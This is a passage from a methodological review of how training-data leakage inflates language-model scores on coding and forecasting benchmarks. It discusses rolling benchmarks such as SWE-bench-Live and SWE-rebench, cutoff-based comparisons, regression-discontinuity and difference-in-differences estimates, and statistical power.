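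Aleithan and colleagues report that every system scores lower on the new tasks, but they compare the first column of their results with the last, which applies a stricter standard to solutions of the new tasks. Even in that comparison, the score with GPT-3.5 rises. If passing the tests counts as success on both benchmarks, the two agents lose more than half of their scores, while both retrieval systems improve.

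SWE-agent allows a fairer comparison, because Aleithan and colleagues also read its passing patches on the original benchmark. For 82 of the 251 patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, and many others were wrong or incomplete. That left 91 correct patches for 2,294 tasks (3.97%), compared with 3 for the 548 new tasks (0.55%). This difference is too large to be due to chance. The missing Django tasks may explain some of it, since models tended to do relatively well on Django. Claude 2, for example, solved 6.15% of the Django tasks and 4.80% of SWE-bench as a whole.

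*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested models on about 400 programming-contest problems, each with a known publication date. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards, which suggested that earlier ones had leaked into their training data. Their results on problems from another site, AtCoder, were steadier. Leakage from LeetCode alone could explain this pattern, but so could a change in the difficulty of LeetCode's problems. Contest problems are also self-contained exercises, so the drop is weak evidence of how often models remember repository fixes.

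### How rolling benchmarks collect tasks

A rolling benchmark keeps adding tasks from recent issues, as Jimenez and colleagues suggested for SWE-bench. Finding issues and fixes is easier than installing each project with the right dependencies and getting its tests to run. This setup took over 200 hours of manual work for SWE-Gym, an earlier dataset. Two projects from 2025 automated it with language models.

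Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft introduced SWE-bench-Live in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. They began with 8,577 Python repositories that had more than 1,000 stars and kept the 2,609 that were active enough and had a valid open-source licence. An agent reads each project's installation files, chooses a base image and installs dependencies until the project's own tests run. A second agent checks the result. The package installer can install only versions released by the date of the base commit. This prevents newer packages from breaking old code and should also keep out later releases of the project itself.

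Zhang and colleagues then repeat SWE-bench's before-and-after test runs several times and drop tasks with inconsistent results. Their first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues opened between 1 January 2024 and 20 April 2025. They planned to add more every month.

The other is SWE-rebench, which Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built at Nebius, a cloud-computing company. They used a public archive of GitHub events to find about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. They then narrowed these to about 153,400 candidates using rules similar to those of SWE-bench, plus a limit of 15 changed files.

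A language model then wrote up to three sets of installation instructions per task and corrected them when they failed. The instructions worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Test runs like those in SWE-bench left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Another model, trained on the human ratings behind SWE-bench Verified, labelled each task for clarity, difficulty and the quality of its tests. Its labels for test quality were right only 67% of the time.

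Most of these tasks are meant for training agents. The benchmark itself had 294 tasks from 169 repositories in the 2025 paper. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model on it five times with the same simple harness. They kept adding tasks until at least September 2025, the date of the newer set that Prathifkumar and colleagues used.

The SWE-rebench leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues created before the model's release. This rule is cautious, since a model's training data ends some time before its release. But splitting tasks by release date is a poor way to measure the gap between pass rates before and after the training cutoff. Tasks from between the cutoff and the release would count as exposed although the model hadn't seen them, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

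### SWE-bench-Live by quarter

Zhang and colleagues grouped the 1,319 tasks by the quarter in which users opened the issues. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, solved 19.25% of all tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its pass rate fell slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025. The paper shows the quarterly values only in a chart.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer issues are no harder than older ones and that the benchmark's difficulty is steady. Jimenez and colleagues had concluded from a similarly flat line that memorisation wasn't helping. The first conclusion holds only if leakage doesn't affect the scores, and the second holds only if difficulty is steady. A flat line could also mean that the newer tasks were easier and that this made up for the lack of leaked fixes.

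Anthropic puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training cutoff in late 2024, so nearly all the tasks from the first four quarters come from before it, and that part of the line gives no evidence about leakage. The useful comparison is between 2024 and early 2025, and the model's score does not drop. But with roughly 250 tasks per quarter, that comparison has a margin of error of about 5 points, more than a quarter of the score.

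The same model and agent solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, more than twice their score on SWE-bench-Live. Zhang and colleagues see this gap as a possible sign of overfitting to the older benchmark. Within SWE-bench-Live, they found that the agent solved 22.96% of the 216 tasks from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89% of the other 1,103. They treat this difference as further support for overfitting, although 4 points is within the margin of error.

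The agent solved 43.20% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 22.96% of the new tasks from SWE-bench projects. New issues therefore seem to lower the agent's pass rate by about 20 points even when the projects are familiar, but the mix of projects is very different. Matplotlib and Pylint supply 142 of the 216 new tasks, while Django, which dominates SWE-bench Verified, supplies none.

The fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also larger. The average gold patch changes 103 lines in 3.3 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or over 100 lines. Comparing the two benchmarks on fixes of similar size would show how much of the 24-point difference remains. SWE-bench-Live also lacked the human screening used for SWE-bench Verified.

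### Two slices of SWE-rebench

Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks from January 2025 with tasks from March and April 2025. They don't state in their results how many tasks each period has, but the percentages fit 117 and 105 tasks. The table shows eight of the 13 model configurations they tested, with SWE-bench Verified scores where reported.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | January 2025 | March–April 2025 |
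|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

Badertdinov and colleagues single out GPT-4.1 as the only model whose score clearly fell. Leakage is an unlikely explanation because OpenAI gives the model's training cutoff as June 2024, so both slices should be new to it even though it came out in April 2025. The drop of 4.4 points is also within the range of chance. Badertdinov and colleagues report errors of around one point, but these only measure how much a score varies when the same tasks are repeated. Chance differences in which tasks fell in each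 slice add roughly another 5 points of uncertainty.

The slices are more useful as a measure of how much pass rates move without leakage. Four models in the table (the older DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and the two Qwen models) came out before 2025, so they could not have learned any of these fixes in training. All four still did better on the later slice, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. A 3-point gap between pass rates before and after a cutoff would therefore be unremarkable on a benchmark of this size.

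All seven models with scores on both benchmarks did worse on the March and April tasks from SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that leakage may have inflated some of the older scores. They also acknowledge that an automatic pipeline lets through badly described or unsolvable tasks, which would lower every model's score on SWE-rebench. The drop alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

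Comparing the two DeepSeek versions gives a better clue, because any flaw in the tasks affects both. The March version beats the December one by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but by only about one point across the two fresh slices combined. DeepSeek may have trained the newer version on more material related to SWE-bench, or the newer version may be better at the short, clearly described fixes that SWE-bench Verified contains. With 222 fresh tasks, the difference could also be due to chance.

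### Compiler bugs fixed after a model's release

In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 229 bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. The bugs dated from the year up to 26 August 2025. The researchers compared bugs that developers had fixed before each model's release with bugs fixed afterwards. Only two of the models had bugs in both groups. The researchers ran both models in a general agent, mini-SWE-agent, and in one they had designed for LLVM.

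| Model and agent | Solved, fixed before release | Solved, fixed after release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, general agent | 45 of 215 (20.9%) | 3 of 14 (21.4%) |
| GPT-5, LLVM agent | 106 of 215 (49.3%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general agent | 19 of 208 (9.1%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLVM agent | 28 of 208 (13.5%) | 5 of 21 (23.8%) |

Both models did at least as well on the later bugs as on the earlier ones, and Zheng, Li and colleagues conclude from this that leakage does not appear to have a substantial effect. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the sample for GPT-5 is too small. GPT-5 came out 19 days before the collection ended, so it has only 14 later bugs. It succeeded on three of them, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 5% to 50%.

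The split is also too late for GPT-5, whose training cutoff OpenAI gives as the end of September 2024, about a month after the earliest issues in the set. Most of the bugs in the "before" group were therefore new to the model as well, so the comparison is largely between two sets of unseen bugs. The same data would have allowed a sensible test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cutoff Google gives as January 2025, with many bugs on each side of that date.

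GPT-5's jump from 49.3% to 85.7% with the LLVM agent is hard to attribute to chance, and leakage should have made the pass rate fall after the cutoff. Zheng, Li and colleagues suggest that the later group contained few medium and hard bugs. There were only 5, but they made up a larger share of GPT-5's 14 later bugs than medium and hard bugs did of the full set (57 of 229). Something else made the later bugs easier for this model and agent, and it could have concealed a substantial leakage effect.

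An LLVM developer also reviewed the patches that passed and rejected most of them. With the general agent, neither model produced a valid patch for any of the later bugs. With the LLVM agent, GPT-5 produced valid patches for 4 of its 14 later bugs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2 of its 21. These counts are too small to show a trend.

### Issue age in DISTDEBUG-BENCH

Jiang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but did not split the tasks at a cutoff. For each of 13 models, they calculated the correlation between the age of an issue and how much of the faulty code the model located, across all 120 bugs. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear increase in score with age, and 0 means no linear relation. If older issues were easier because they had more time to spread into training data, the correlations should be positive.

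The 13 correlations ranged from −0.112 to 0.062, and ten were negative. With 120 bugs, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.18 in either direction, which includes all 13. For GPT-5.4, the number of comments on an issue made no difference either.

This is evidence against a steady advantage for older issues. It is much weaker evidence against leakage, which may depend on whether a fix was public before the cutoff rather than how long it had been public. Because the 120 bugs are historical, most of them probably predate the models' cutoffs, which would leave few unexposed tasks for comparison.

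Jiang and colleagues say their results don't rule out memorisation. They also tested recall directly by giving GPT-5.4 only the project name and issue ID for 66 of the bugs, without the repository. It named none of the faulty files or functions. When it had the bug report, it found 17.1% of the faulty functions with the issue ID and 21.1% without it, so the ID didn't help.

GPT-5.4 did worse on bugs that developers had taken longer to resolve, with a correlation of −0.239 between its scores and resolution time after adjusting for the project and the issue's age. In a rolling benchmark, an issue from the latest month can become a task only if somebody fixes it within weeks, so the newest tasks may be easier than the older ones. This would raise the later pass rate and hide some of the leakage that the pre/post gap is meant to reveal.

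## Telling leakage apart from recency and difficulty

A model can do worse on tasks from after its training cutoff even if none of the earlier fixes leaked. Its training data describes projects as they stood before the cutoff, and that knowledge goes out of date as developers change the code. A programmer who last looked at Django in June would likewise find a July bug easier than one from the following spring. This advantage, called recency, is legitimate, but like leakage it is tied to the cutoff date and makes scores drop on later tasks.

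Leakage can also raise scores on earlier tasks without creating a gap between earlier and later scores, because the later tasks may be easier. This is one reason the flat pass rates on SWE-bench-Live were hard to interpret.

### A gap that leakage can't explain

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran the usual before-and-after comparison in a setting where leakage should have been impossible. They used ForecastBench, a collection of dated questions about future events. For each of five models, they kept only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's training cutoff, and split them at the middle date. They scored each forecast by subtracting its squared error from that of the crowd's forecast.

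GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had significantly lower error on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. For comparison, answering 50% to every question gives an error of 0.25. A researcher using this comparison to detect leakage would have wrongly flagged all four models for memorising outcomes, since nobody knew those outcomes when the models' training data ended.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period of usable questions, and its gap was 0.017. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, the other four gaps shrank to 0.017 or less. They conclude that a gap's size depends on how much time the questions span, not on the model. That conclusion is tentative, because the margins of error for the shorter period are wide enough to include a gap of 0.04 in every model. The four false alarms would still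 be false alarms if it were wrong, provided the documented cutoffs are right.

Recency may not be the only cause, since the kinds of questions may also have changed over time. Comparing a model with the crowd corrects only for difficulty that affects both equally.

### Why pass rates alone are not enough

Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of data from this kind of comparison can separate leakage from the other causes. Their theorem is about forecasting errors, but it applies to any score with fixed limits, including pass rates.

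Let g be a task's date minus the model's training cutoff, so that g is negative for earlier tasks. Let x stand for anything measurable about the task's difficulty, such as the size of the fix. The observed pass rate r is the sum of the pass rate r₀ that the model would have with legitimate knowledge alone and the amount L that leakage adds:

r(x, g) = r₀(x, g) + L(x, g), where L ≥ 0 if g < 0, and L = 0 if g ≥ 0

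The conditions on L mean that leakage doesn't lower the pass rate on earlier tasks and doesn't affect later ones. The aim is to find B, the average of L over the earlier tasks. According to the theorem, the results are compatible with every value of B in the range

0 ≤ B ≤ E[r(x, g) | g < 0]

where the upper limit is simply the pass rate on the earlier tasks. If a model solves 62% of them, leakage may have added nothing, or all 62 points, or anything in between.

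To prove this, let t be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose that on earlier tasks the legitimate pass rate was (1 − t) · r and leakage added the remaining t · r, while on later tasks all of r was legitimate. These assumptions satisfy every condition and imply exactly the results that the researchers observed, whatever the value of t. As t goes from 0 to 1, B goes from zero to the whole pass rate, and it can't go any higher because r₀ can't be negative. Testing more tasks gives a more accurate value of r but doesn't narrow the range.

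The upper end of the range is implausible in practice. It would mean that, without leakage, a model that solves half the tasks from the day after its cutoff would have solved none from the day before. But to rule that out, a researcher has to assume something about how r₀ varies around the cutoff, and the pass rates can't justify that assumption. Other evidence can narrow the range. For example, if a model reproduces a gold patch with its line numbers, that is direct evidence of leakage on that task.

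*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) examines how properties of the patch, the repository and the issue affect agents' success across 51,000 tasks. Researchers could use these properties to make the earlier and later groups more alike. This would help, but the theorem already allows for differences in x, so recency and leakage would remain mixed even if the two groups were equally difficult.

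The same amount of recall also raises a model's pass rate more on a harder benchmark. Suppose a model reproduces a remembered solution with probability w and otherwise attempts the task without recall, with a success rate of p₀. Leakage then adds w · (1 − p₀) to its pass rate. If w is 10%, leakage adds 1 percentage point on tasks the model would otherwise solve 90% of the time, but 8 points on tasks it would otherwise solve 20% of the time.

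### A jump at the cutoff

One way to narrow the range is to look only at tasks close to the cutoff. If a model's legitimate pass rate changes gradually with the date of the task, it should be almost the same for tasks from the week before the cutoff and the week after. Leakage, by contrast, should stop at the cutoff. Any sudden drop there is then due to leakage:

J = (pass rate just before the cutoff) − (pass rate just after it)

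This method is called regression discontinuity. To apply it, researchers:

1. choose a window, such as 160 days on each side of the cutoff;
2. estimate the pass rate on each side, ideally by fitting a trend and reading off its value at the cutoff;
3. subtract the later value from the earlier one;
4. repeat the calculation with other windows, and at dates where the model has no cutoff and there should be no jump.

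A wide window brings back recency and changes in difficulty, especially if researchers compare simple averages instead of fitted trends, but a narrow one may contain too few tasks.

The assumption of gradual change fails if the benchmark changes at the cutoff, for example because its builders added a project or a new filter that month. Leakage may also taper off as the cutoff approaches, because a fix merged a week before it has had little time to spread and few copies may have reached the training data. A task from after the cutoff may have had a draft of its fix public before then, as django-14725 did. Both effects shrink the jump at the cutoff, so a small jump doesn't rule out heavy leakage of older fixes.

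The method can't be used to test a current model on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's fixes all date from before October 2023, so none of its tasks come after a 2025 cutoff. Even when a benchmark has tasks on both sides of the cutoff, the jump measures leakage only near it. Estimating the total requires extending the later trend backwards over the earlier tasks. Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. The estimated correction ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve and the period they used, so they didn't adjust the score.

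### Subtracting a control model's change

The other method, difference-in-differences, uses a control model to estimate how much the pass rate would have changed without leakage. Both models attempt the same tasks, and researchers subtract the control's gap from the target's:

Excess = (target before − target after) − (control before − control after)

The excess equals B if the control learned none of the tested fixes in training and if, without leakage, the target's pass rate would have changed by the same amount as the control's. The models don't have to be equally good, because a constant difference between their pass rates cancels out. If the mix of tasks differs before and after the cutoff, researchers also need to reweight the results to compare similar tasks.

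A weak control model usually makes leakage look larger than it is. A model that can barely use its knowledge of recent code gains little from recency, so subtracting its small gap leaves most of the target's recency benefit in the excess. A control that benefits more from recency than the target does makes leakage look smaller and can hide it.

Zhang and Stadie give an example of a weak control from LiveCodeBench. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was certainly clean, because its training cutoff came before all the problems. With it as the control, the excess for GPT-4o was 14.5 to 16.8 points. But Zhang and Stadie rejected the comparison because the two models' quarterly results were only weakly correlated (0.36 to 0.39).

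Researchers can check for such a mismatch on tasks from after both models' cutoffs, where neither should benefit from training leakage. If the target's lead over the control shrinks by half a point per month on those tasks, and the earlier and later groups are ten months apart on average, the mismatch alone would add 5 points to the excess. This check can't prove that the models would have moved together before the target's cutoff without leakage.

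Few models can serve as clean controls, because a control's training cutoff must come before the benchmark's earliest task, and models that old are usually weak. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found no clean model for nine of the 11 benchmarks in a set of results from 12 models. A larger set of 69 models had only a handful of clean ones, all old and weak. On a benchmark of school maths problems, the estimated effect of exposure changed from positive to negative when they averaged the questions differently. Clean controls are even harder to find for SWE-bench Verified, because half its issues date from 2020 or earlier, before any model could work as a coding agent.

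A control model trained on every task can still help measure a jump in the target model's scores at the target's cutoff. If the control's training data extends past the whole window, its own leakage shouldn't change suddenly at that date. The difference between its scores just before and just after the date should then reflect only changes in the tasks, and researchers can subtract it from the target's difference. This gives the leakage near the target's cutoff, but not the total.

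Results recorded before the answers existed make a better control. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the events happened, so they can't contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared new forecasts by GPT-5.5 with old ones by related models and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. The largest jump at dates without a cutoff was 0.048, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because only 60 questions came before the cutoff. A coding equivalent would be patches that agents wrote for open issues before anyone had fixed them.

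### The jumps on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie applied the jump method, with controls, to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems and published results for two older models. They compared pass rates in the 160 days before and after each assumed cutoff and subtracted the same difference for the control models. For GPT-4o, there were about 200 problems in each 160-day window around its real cutoff. The table shows the excess in percentage points.

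| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 9.0 (own cutoff) | 1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | 9.5 (own cutoff) |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | 6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | 12.8 |

Only the jumps at the models' own cutoffs are statistically significant. Claude's largest value is at December 2024, but so few problems follow that date that its 95% interval runs from about −23 to +33 points. The value of 6.9 at May 2024 is to be expected, since that window shares most of its problems with the April window.

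The evidence for GPT-4o's jump is stronger than the evidence for Claude's. GPT-4o's jump stays between 8.4 and 10.0 points for windows of 100 to 300 days, although it is significant only for windows of 160 days or more. It also remains after adjusting for difficulty, whereas Claude's falls to 7.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the two main controls, may have too early a cutoff to serve as one. Zhang and Stadie treat its cutoff as falling after the last problem, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists it as October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's. If that date is right, DeepSeek-R1's own leakage may have stopped at the same point as GPT-4o's, which would hide some of GPT-4o's leakage when the two are compared. The effect appears to be small, since the jump is 8.6 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the only control and 9.4 with only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

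Zhang and Stadie then ran four newer models, all with 2024 cutoffs, on the same problems. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi K2 showed almost no jump, at 0.5 and −0.2 points, but their intervals extend above 7 points, so moderate leakage remains possible. DeepSeek-V3 had a marginal jump of 5.1 points (interval −1.3 to 11.5) at its July 2024 cutoff. Its jumps were larger at April and May 2024, neither of which was its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie suggest that solutions to that spring's contests may have leaked without a sharp end date, but they don't claim to have detected leakage.

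GPT-5's result was −11.9 points, which is significant but opposite in direction to what leakage would produce. By the paper's formula, the controls' pass rates fell more than GPT-5's on the later problems, although its text describes the reverse. Either way, the models' pass rates didn't change in parallel. A bias of that size could just as easily hide leakage or produce a false positive in another comparison.

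These results are good evidence that leakage raised GPT-4o's pass rate on problems from shortly before its cutoff, and somewhat weaker evidence that it did the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like the original LiveCodeBench results, they provide little evidence about leakage of repository fixes.

### Tests with planted leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested whether a jump can reveal leakage of a known size by training two copies of an open-weight Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other, so both copies gained similar recent knowledge but only the first learned the answers.

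The leaked copy had no advantage on questions whose answers it hadn't seen. Its advantage rose with the number of documents per question, reaching 0.063 at 64 documents. At the artificial cutoff, the leaked copy's score dropped by 0.052, while the clean copy's dropped by only 0.012. The leaked copy's score did not drop at an earlier date where nothing had changed.

The method therefore located the leakage correctly but overstated how much the leakage helped. The average gain on the leaked questions was 0.024, less than half the jump. In the documents, 83% of the outcomes were "no", so the leaked copy also leaned towards "no" on later questions, which made its forecasts for them worse. A jump can include side effects like this as well as the benefit of remembering answers.

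Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch with and without copies of benchmark questions. One copy of a question in the training data added about 1 point of accuracy, 16 copies added 21 points and 256 copies added 40. The effect of leakage can therefore vary widely with the number of copies, even among questions that all predate the cutoff.

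### Questions rewritten by a language model

The way researchers write the questions can also remove the gap in accuracy before and after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 questions about results in mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, then tested eight models with cutoffs within that period. Accuracy rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and by 2.2 points on average across all 16. It should have fallen if the models had memorised the older papers.

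The researchers then deleted terms from the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill in the blanks. On one set of papers, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on those published after their training cutoffs. On 400 papers from the new collection, the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Filling in a missing term depends more on having read the abstract, or on knowing the field's current vocabulary, than solving a mathematical problem does, so this comparison changes the skill being tested as well as the wording.

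The experiment on LiveCodeBench tests rewriting more directly. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite 400 contest problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the algorithm that solves each one. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions. The paper presents this result only in a chart and gives no margin of error.

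Rewriting questions doesn't always remove the drop in scores after a model's cutoff. On multiple-choice questions about news events, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower after its cutoff with the original wording and 5.0 points lower with the new wording.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues warn that the absence of a drop doesn't show that a benchmark is free of leakage. They chose 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, whose developers publish that data, and estimated which training documents most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for the questions with blanks, but only 17.5% of the time for questions written by a language model, although OLMo 2 had been trained on all 40 papers.

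Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned four models on the original wording of 100 school maths problems to measure how much of the gain in accuracy remains when the problems are reworded. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had not been trained on. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore remained, although the interval for that share runs from 50% to 113%.

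If most of a leak's benefit survives rewording, the drop on LiveCodeBench should also have remained after the problems were rewritten. The kind of rewriting may explain the difference. Opoku and Banahene kept every number and the final answer, so a model that remembered the answer could still use it. The LiveCodeBench rewrites changed the names and test values, and the model still had to write a working program.

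A lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove leakage either. In the data that Xiao and Cheng analysed, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, because the paraphrases were harder. Without those clean models for comparison, the drop would have looked like leakage.

### Repository tasks with rewritten descriptions

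In SWE-bench Pro, people rewrote the issue descriptions. A model's pass rate on such tasks might not fall after its training cutoff even if it had learned some of the older fixes. This is an inference from other kinds of questions, because neither *Test of Time* nor *CleanScore* covers repository tasks.

The effect may well be weaker than on LiveCodeBench, because an agent also sees the repository, where the original file names, function names and surrounding code can all remind the model of the fix. Rewriting the issue also leaves the hidden tests unchanged, so a memorised gold patch still passes, just as a memorised answer was still correct for the maths paraphrases. Rewriting may therefore leave most of the advantage in place. Whether it would also hide the drop at the cutoff is unknown.

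Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They rewrote the issue description and also changed the repository, by renaming files, functions and classes, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. Together, these changes lowered four models' pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused the largest drop of any single change.

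These drops could mean only that the changes made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to SWE-rebench tasks newer than the models. Pass rates on those tasks held steady, although the agents needed more work to solve them. This is a difference-in-differences comparison with new tasks in place of a control model, and it supports the view that the models relied on something familiar in SWE-bench Verified.

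It is less clear what was familiar, because the drop combines memory of the fixes with ordinary knowledge of well-known code. An experienced Django developer who remembered none of the benchmark fixes would be slower too if somebody renamed every class. The two benchmarks also come from different mixes of projects. Changing only the issue descriptions, on tasks from the same projects before and after a cutoff, would test the inference about SWE-bench Pro directly.

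### A worked example

In an invented example, a target model and a control model attempt 300 tasks from before the target's training cutoff and 200 from after it.

| Model | 300 earlier tasks | 200 later tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Control | 58% | 53% | 5 points |

The target's gap is 10 points, with a standard error of 4.5, so it would pass the usual test of statistical significance. But the control also has a gap of 5 points, so only the other 5 points of the target's gap might be due to leakage.

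The excess is less certain than the gap because it combines four pass rates. If the two models' results are independent, its standard error is

√(0.62 · 0.38/300 + 0.52 · 0.48/200 + 0.58 · 0.42/300 + 0.53 · 0.47/200) ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −7.5 to 17.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with no leakage, but also with leakage that accounts for more than a quarter of the target's score on the earlier tasks.

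Zhang and Stadie, like Xiao and Cheng, calculate the smallest effect a study can reliably detect as 2.8 standard errors. A real effect of that size would give a significant result 80% of the time. In this study, the smallest detectable effect is about 18 points, so the study would probably not detect a leakage effect of 10 points.

Pairing the results by task makes the comparison more precise. For each task, researchers subtract the control model's result from the target model's, which gives 1 if only the target solved it, −1 if only the control did, and 0 otherwise. They then compare the average difference before and after the cutoff. Because both models tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, the subtraction removes much of the noise from task difficulty.

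If the models in the example disagree on 20% of the tasks, the standard error falls to 4.1 points and the smallest reliably detectable effect to about 11. If they disagree on only 10%, these fall to 2.9 and 8 points. The 5-point excess is therefore still too small to detect reliably, even with pairing. With 20% disagreement, reliably detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 1,250 tasks on each side of the cutoff.

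Real studies may need more tasks because those from the same project tend to be alike. A hundred Django tasks carry less information than a hundred tasks from different projects. Zhang and Stadie allow for similar clustering in their forecasting questions by resampling whole groups, defined by source and month, when they calculate intervals. Repository tasks could be grouped by project. Running each model several times reduces the effect of random variation between runs but can't make up for having too few tasks.

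A small comparison can suggest leakage where there is none. On the two 2025 slices of SWE-rebench, GPT-4.1 shows an excess of 7.2 points when the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 is the control, even though neither model could have learned the fixes in either slice during training.

### Uncertain cutoffs, later training and run-time lookup

All these methods need an accurate cutoff date, but many companies give only a month, and some only a year. An error of a month or two can erase a jump. When Zhang and Stadie moved GPT-5.5's assumed cutoff 30 days later, its jump on the forecasting questions fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and at 60 days it was 0.005. Each shift added unexposed questions from after the real cutoff to the earlier group. That group grew from 60 questions to 101 and then 314, so exposed questions made up a smaller share of it each time.

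If the assumed date is earlier than the real one, exposed tasks enter the later group instead and raise its pass rate. If the assumed date is so early that both groups lie within the training period, leakage that affects them equally cancels out. Zhang and Stadie faced this problem with a Qwen model whose cutoff they knew only to be in 2026. They recommend reporting how the estimate changes with the assumed date.

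A model may not have a single cutoff. Companies first train a model on a huge body of text and later on smaller sets of examples, which can include newer repository tasks. Suppose the main training data ends in January, but the company later trains the model on fixes collected until June. If the documentation gives only the January date, tasks from February to June will look unexposed, and their higher pass rate will shrink the gap between tasks from before and after the cutoff. Leakage may also fade in several steps, with no clear jump at any of them. The theorem assumes that no such training happens after the cutoff, which readers could check if companies gave a separate date for each stage of training.

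Run-time leakage doesn't depend on the cutoff, because an agent can look up the fix for a task of any date. Suppose lookup adds 8 points to the target's pass rate on both groups in the worked example. Without it, the target would have scored 54% and 44%. The gap is 10 points either way, so neither the gap nor its excess over the control reveals that both scores are 8 points too high.

Lookup can also create a false sign of training leakage. Older fixes have had more time to spread across the web, so an agent may find them more often than newer ones. If the target searches more than the control, it will then have a positive excess even if it learned none of the fixes in training. To measure training leakage, researchers therefore need to block access to the web and the repository's later history, and run both models in the same harness.

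## How benchmark maintainers can watch for leakage

While they build a benchmark, maintainers can record most of the details that outsiders who suspect leakage would have to reconstruct much later, such as a task's dates, environment and likely presence in the training data. They can then repeat the same checks whenever a company releases a new model.

Benchmark maintainers have no standard routine for detecting leakage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, sought comments on draft guidelines until the end of March 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Several evaluators already seal the test environment, hold back tasks and review transcripts, but most of the record-keeping and nearly all the rules for acting on a bad result are still proposals.

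### Recording where each task came from

One proposal is to record, for each task, when the issue was opened, when any version of the fix first became public, when the fix was merged and released, and when the benchmark came out. The date of the first public version matters most for training leakage, and a benchmark builder who already has the issue open can find it in minutes.

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026), a benchmark on detecting security flaws in Java code, labels each of its 30,637 code samples with the date the flaw's public record appeared. Software splits the test set at each model's training cutoff, and users are expected to publish both the overall score and the score on samples dated after the cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4, 59% of one test set falls before the cutoff.

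Six of the eight models that Szolnoki and Antal compared this way scored higher on the later samples, one scored lower and one didn't change. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the earlier flaws were harder. The scores come from only 200 samples, so some of the differences may also be due to chance. Some fixes may have been public before the recorded date, as with django-14725. Publishing both scores is still worthwhile, but the difference between them doesn't measure leakage.

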